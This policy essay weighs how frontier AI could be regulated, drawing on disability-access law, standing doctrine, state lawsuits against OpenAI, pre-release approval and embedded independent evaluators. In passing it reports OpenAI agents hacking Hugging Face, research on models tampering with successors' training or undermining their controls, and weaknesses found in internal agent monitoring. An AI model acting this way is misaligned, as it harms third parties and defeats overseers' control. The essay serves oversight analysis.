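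*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Developers facing a general duty of care would have good reason to ask for a safe harbor, as builders did in 1988. Officials deciding whether to block a model would need more exact requirements, because a developer could challenge the decision in court and ask which requirement its model had failed.

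## Where frontier AI differs from buildings: who is harmed, who can inspect and who can sue

A wheelchair user who meets a step at a shop door can see what is wrong and who is responsible, and the ADA lets that person sue without waiting for the government. Enforcement is harder when the danger comes from a frontier AI model. People may not know they are at risk until something goes wrong, the evidence may be on the developer's private computers, and a court may rule too late to help. Enforcement should be easier in one respect, because a regulator would have only a few developers to watch.

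### What a plaintiff must show in federal court

Federal courts can decide only real disputes, so a plaintiff needs standing, meaning a personal stake in the case. *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, requires that the plaintiff have a concrete, personal injury that is actual or imminent, that the defendant likely caused it, and that a favorable ruling would likely remedy it. The wheelchair user meets all three requirements because the step keeps them out, the owner is responsible for it, and a court can order a ramp.

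A plaintiff must show more than a violation of the law. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. A class of 8,185 people sued, but TransUnion had sent misleading reports about only 1,853 of them to other businesses during the period in question. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that only those 1,853 could seek damages for the company's careless procedures, even though Congress had given consumers a right to sue.

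Suppose Congress required an independent test of every frontier model before release and let any user sue a developer that skipped it. A user who followed an untested model's medical advice and ended up in the hospital could sue in federal court. A million unharmed users of the same model could not claim damages there, even though the developer had broken the law.

People who fear a future disaster have an even weaker claim. A risk of harm doesn't by itself support damages, and it can support a court order to prevent the harm only if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". In a 2009 case, environmental groups argued that some of their members were statistically likely to visit the land affected by a government decision. The Supreme Court held, again five to four, that this was not enough to let the groups sue. By the same reasoning, a sound estimate that a model will help someone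 carry out a cyberattack next year would probably not let anyone sue today, because nobody could say who the victim would be.

### The AI harms that already have claimants

Many AI harms have identifiable victims. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and fed users' delusions. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco, also on October 14, and the group behind those suits had already filed a dozen others.

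OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states' claims are allegations, so they show that AI harms can get into court, not that the plaintiffs will win.

The states' suits also avoid the federal standing rules, which don't bind state courts. *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, by the law firm BCLP, notes that some plaintiffs may turn to state courts because the requirements are more lenient. An attorney general enforcing a consumer protection law generally doesn't have to be a victim of the violation. Even in federal court, a state can sometimes sue to protect its residents. In 1907 the Supreme Court let Georgia sue over fumes from copper works in a neighboring state.

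But most of the harms in these complaints have already happened to particular people. The complaints come closest to the more severe risks where they cite the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Hugging Face is now an identifiable victim, but in June it could not have known that it would be one.

The states' main theory also depends on what OpenAI told the public. A developer that promised nothing about safety would be harder to sue for deception, even if its models were more dangerous. California's SB 53 creates a similar incentive to promise less.

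Congress could let slightly more people sue by requiring developers to publish their test results. In 1998 the Supreme Court allowed people to sue for information that a federal law entitled them to see. The *TransUnion* decision makes such a suit less certain unless the plaintiff can show that not having the information caused some harm. A public agency is a more reliable enforcer for dangers that haven't yet harmed anyone, because it can act on a violation without an injured person.

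### What a court can repair afterwards

If a doorway is too narrow, a judge can order the owner to widen it. The work costs more than it would have during construction and doesn't make up for the visits a wheelchair user has already missed, but from then on the building is accessible. Some AI faults are even easier to fix, because a developer can repair a chatbot's filter for every user in a day, while a hotel chain has to send builders to each hotel.

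Other AI harms are permanent. A court cannot reverse a death, and if a developer publishes the files of a dangerous model, no order could retrieve every copy made around the world. Damages can compensate some victims, and the prospect of paying them gives developers a reason to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines a limit on this incentive, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. A company with $30 billion in assets would lose the same amount in a $300 billion disaster as in a $30 billion one, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the larger. The paper considers whether frontier developers could pay about $20 billion in damages, a figure chosen because insurers could feasibly cover all or most of it. Damages from a much larger disaster could exceed both a developer's assets and its insurance.

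Legal scholars have used such problems to argue for rules that apply before harm occurs. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) summarizes work by Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski, who argue that early regulation lets society influence how companies design AI systems instead of only compensating people afterwards. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) favors stronger liability for developers but accepts that lawsuits cannot prevent every harm and must be combined with regulation.

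Lawsuits can address dangers that nobody foresaw, whereas a regulator has to anticipate a danger before writing a rule about it. Plaintiffs can also use a lawsuit to obtain a company's internal documents, which may show that its staff knew about a fault. A court can sometimes block a release before it causes harm. To get such an order, a plaintiff normally has to show that money could not repair the harm, which would be easy for many severe AI risks. The plaintiff would also have to show that the harm was imminent and that they in particular would suffer it, which would be much harder.

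### Approval before release

Medicines are the best-known example of approval in advance. Before selling a new drug, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective when used as directed. The U.S. Supreme Court described this process in *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). The FDA can also add conditions, such as special training for doctors, use only in hospitals, or monitoring of patients.

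An AI regulator could use similar conditions, which would give it more flexibility than simply approving or rejecting a model. For example, it might let a developer offer a model with strong hacking abilities to approved security teams, require the developer to monitor how those teams use it, and decide later whether to allow a wider release.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers should have to prove their products safe, because they hold most of the information about the dangers. It borrows the argument from a judge's dissent in an international case about nuclear tests. An outsider can hardly prove that a model is dangerous without seeing the developer's tests, so the point about information is convincing. But no developer could prove a general-purpose model safe for every use, especially without reliable ways to measure safety. A drug company seeks approval for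 a stated dose and condition, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. A regulator could more reasonably require proof of narrower claims, such as that a model cannot reach the internet from its test environment.

Approval also takes time, and a regulator that wrongly delays a useful model harms the people the model would have helped. Those people are as hard to identify in advance as the victims of a disaster.

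Standing would also affect an approval system. In the 2024 case, doctors and medical associations objected to the FDA's decisions to relax its restrictions on an abortion drug. The justices ruled unanimously that the plaintiffs had no standing, because they neither used nor prescribed the drug and could not show that the decisions had injured them. The plaintiffs' side had suggested that if they couldn't sue, perhaps nobody could. The Court answered that "some issues may be left to the political and democratic processes."

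If an AI regulator refused to approve a model, the developer could easily show an injury and sue, but members of the public would often be unable to challenge the approval of a dangerous model before it hurt someone. The agency would therefore face more legal risk from a cautious refusal than from a careless approval. Congress could partly offset this imbalance by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and giving an independent official the power to appeal its decisions.

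Builders also need approval, which narrows the contrast with AI. City officials check plans and inspect construction before a new building opens. Federal reviewers also checked plans in the 1970s, but they approved a law school with a ramp that wheelchair users could not use. Advance approval helps only if reviewers examine the right thing, and for AI they may also have to do so well before release.

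### Models that outsiders cannot see

GAO's auditors could walk into a post office with a tape measure, and so could anyone else. Housing law makes use of this openness by letting people who pose as renters to check for discrimination sue in their own right, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1982.

A public AI model is at least as easy to inspect as a building, since anyone with an account can test it thousands of times from home. But developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during this internal use, for example if a model tampers with the training of its successor. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, points out that outside evaluators have often seen only the final version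 of a model shortly before release. Testing at that stage could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development.

Testing the model also leaves out much of what makes it safe or unsafe. Apollo notes that many risks depend on the company's procedures, including whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how its staff respond to a warning. An evaluator has to be inside the company to check these procedures.

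Developers began to allow this in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions.

A later exercise showed what closer access can reveal. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks that a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent testing how OpenAI monitors its own agents. They could read the company's internal code and documents, and they interviewed about a dozen of its staff. They found several previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring that no test of a public chatbot would have shown. The findings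 apply to the system as of July 21, 2026, and OpenAI was already changing it.

### The access that evaluators received in autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised more access in September, after the Hugging Face incident drew attention to what happens inside the companies. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

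OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assignments are limited in time and subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team's work covers training, evaluations and internal use. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

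Critics objected that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly would have good reason not to try.

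OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right. A narrow assignment can be valuable, as the July exercise showed, but an assessor who sees only what the company agrees to show may not learn what to ask about.

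Even employee-like access does not mean that the public will see the evidence. In its first assessment under the arrangement with Anthropic, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had redacted material, and indicate which conclusions depended on it. Apollo negotiated a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI.

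Anthropic's reason for secrecy is plausible, because details of a training method, unlike the slope of a ramp, could help a competitor or a criminal. But readers then have to trust METR's judgment instead of checking its reasoning. A government inspector could receive the same secrets under a legal duty of confidentiality, and the company would not decide what the inspector could publish.

The larger weakness is that all this access is voluntary. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and no federal law requires the company to invite it again. By contrast, GSA's inspector general can audit GSA's headquarters without the building managers' consent.

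### A few developers and many building owners

No agency could visit every shop and hotel in the country, which is one reason the ADA relies on private suits. The twice-yearly audits in the June 2026 House draft would cover only four AI developers. If an agency put six people in each, as METR has done at Anthropic, it would need 24 inspectors, compared with the 18 staff positions the Access Board had in 1979.

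This difference favors AI regulation, since constant inspection can partly make up for the lack of private lawsuits. But a small agency would depend on the companies it regulates for information, and probably for staff with recent experience. A fault in a popular model can also affect millions of people at once, while a careless builder affects only the visitors to one building. Finally, there are few developers only at the frontier. Once a company publishes a model's files, thousands of others can run and modify it, and inspecting the original developer will not reveal what they do.

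### The politics of 1968 and 2026

The Architectural Barriers Act met little opposition in 1968. It put no duties on builders who took no federal money, so few people had much to lose. A law binding AI companies would be more like the later civil rights laws, where builders and business groups won changes to both the 1988 fair housing law and the ADA standards.

AI policy in 2026 divides politicians within parties as well as between them. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans, but a Republican president has ordered federal agencies to challenge many state AI laws. Democratic governors signed the frontier AI laws in California and New York. The October suit involves far fewer attorneys general than the 2023 litigation against Meta, which had 42.

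The division makes a detailed federal law harder to pass and easier for a later administration to weaken. It may also affect which dangers legislators address first. The states' complaints emphasize children and the promises OpenAI made to parents. Harmed children and their parents can testify at hearings and persuade politicians in both parties, much as disabled people did. Disasters that have not happened have no victims to testify, so the risks hardest to bring to court may also get the least political attention. The Hugging Face incident is a partial exception, because a single visible failure led two companies to promise outside inspection within months.

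### What an Access Board for AI would need

CAISI is the most obvious candidate to do for AI what the Access Board did for buildings. Its criteria would need legal effect, and it would need access to models that companies use only internally. If a separate agency enforced the criteria, one official would have more difficulty weakening both the criteria and their enforcement.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes private oversight instead. Developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing their models. They could still be sued over their own use of the models and under statutes such as consumer protection laws, so the proposal would still allow cases like the states' suits against OpenAI. A private body could probably hire experts and revise its rules faster than an agency. But full protection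 would prevent injured people from suing over users' misuse, and they are among the few who can already sue. The paper also considers a weaker version, in which courts would presume that a participating developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The weaker version is better because a victim could still win by showing that the developer had ignored a known danger.

Neither kind of body could do the job with the Access Board's original powers, which did not include binding orders. Withholding federal funds, the Board's main financial penalty, would have little effect on companies that earn most of their money elsewhere. An AI regulator would need the right to enter a developer's offices, examine internal models and monitoring records, and interview employees without the company's approval. It should also be able to order a developer to restrict or stop using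 a model before anyone is hurt. A court should review such orders quickly in case the agency is wrong.

An AI regulator would also need independence from the companies it oversees. Congress eventually gave public members, including disabled people who knew the barriers from experience, a majority on the Access Board. Choosing the public members of an AI board would be harder, because almost everyone is exposed to the severe risks and few people can judge them. Congress could reserve seats for independent security researchers and people whom AI systems have harmed, and bar anyone with a financial stake in a developer. Anthropic already applies a similar rule to its evaluators, who should hold no equity in the company they assess.
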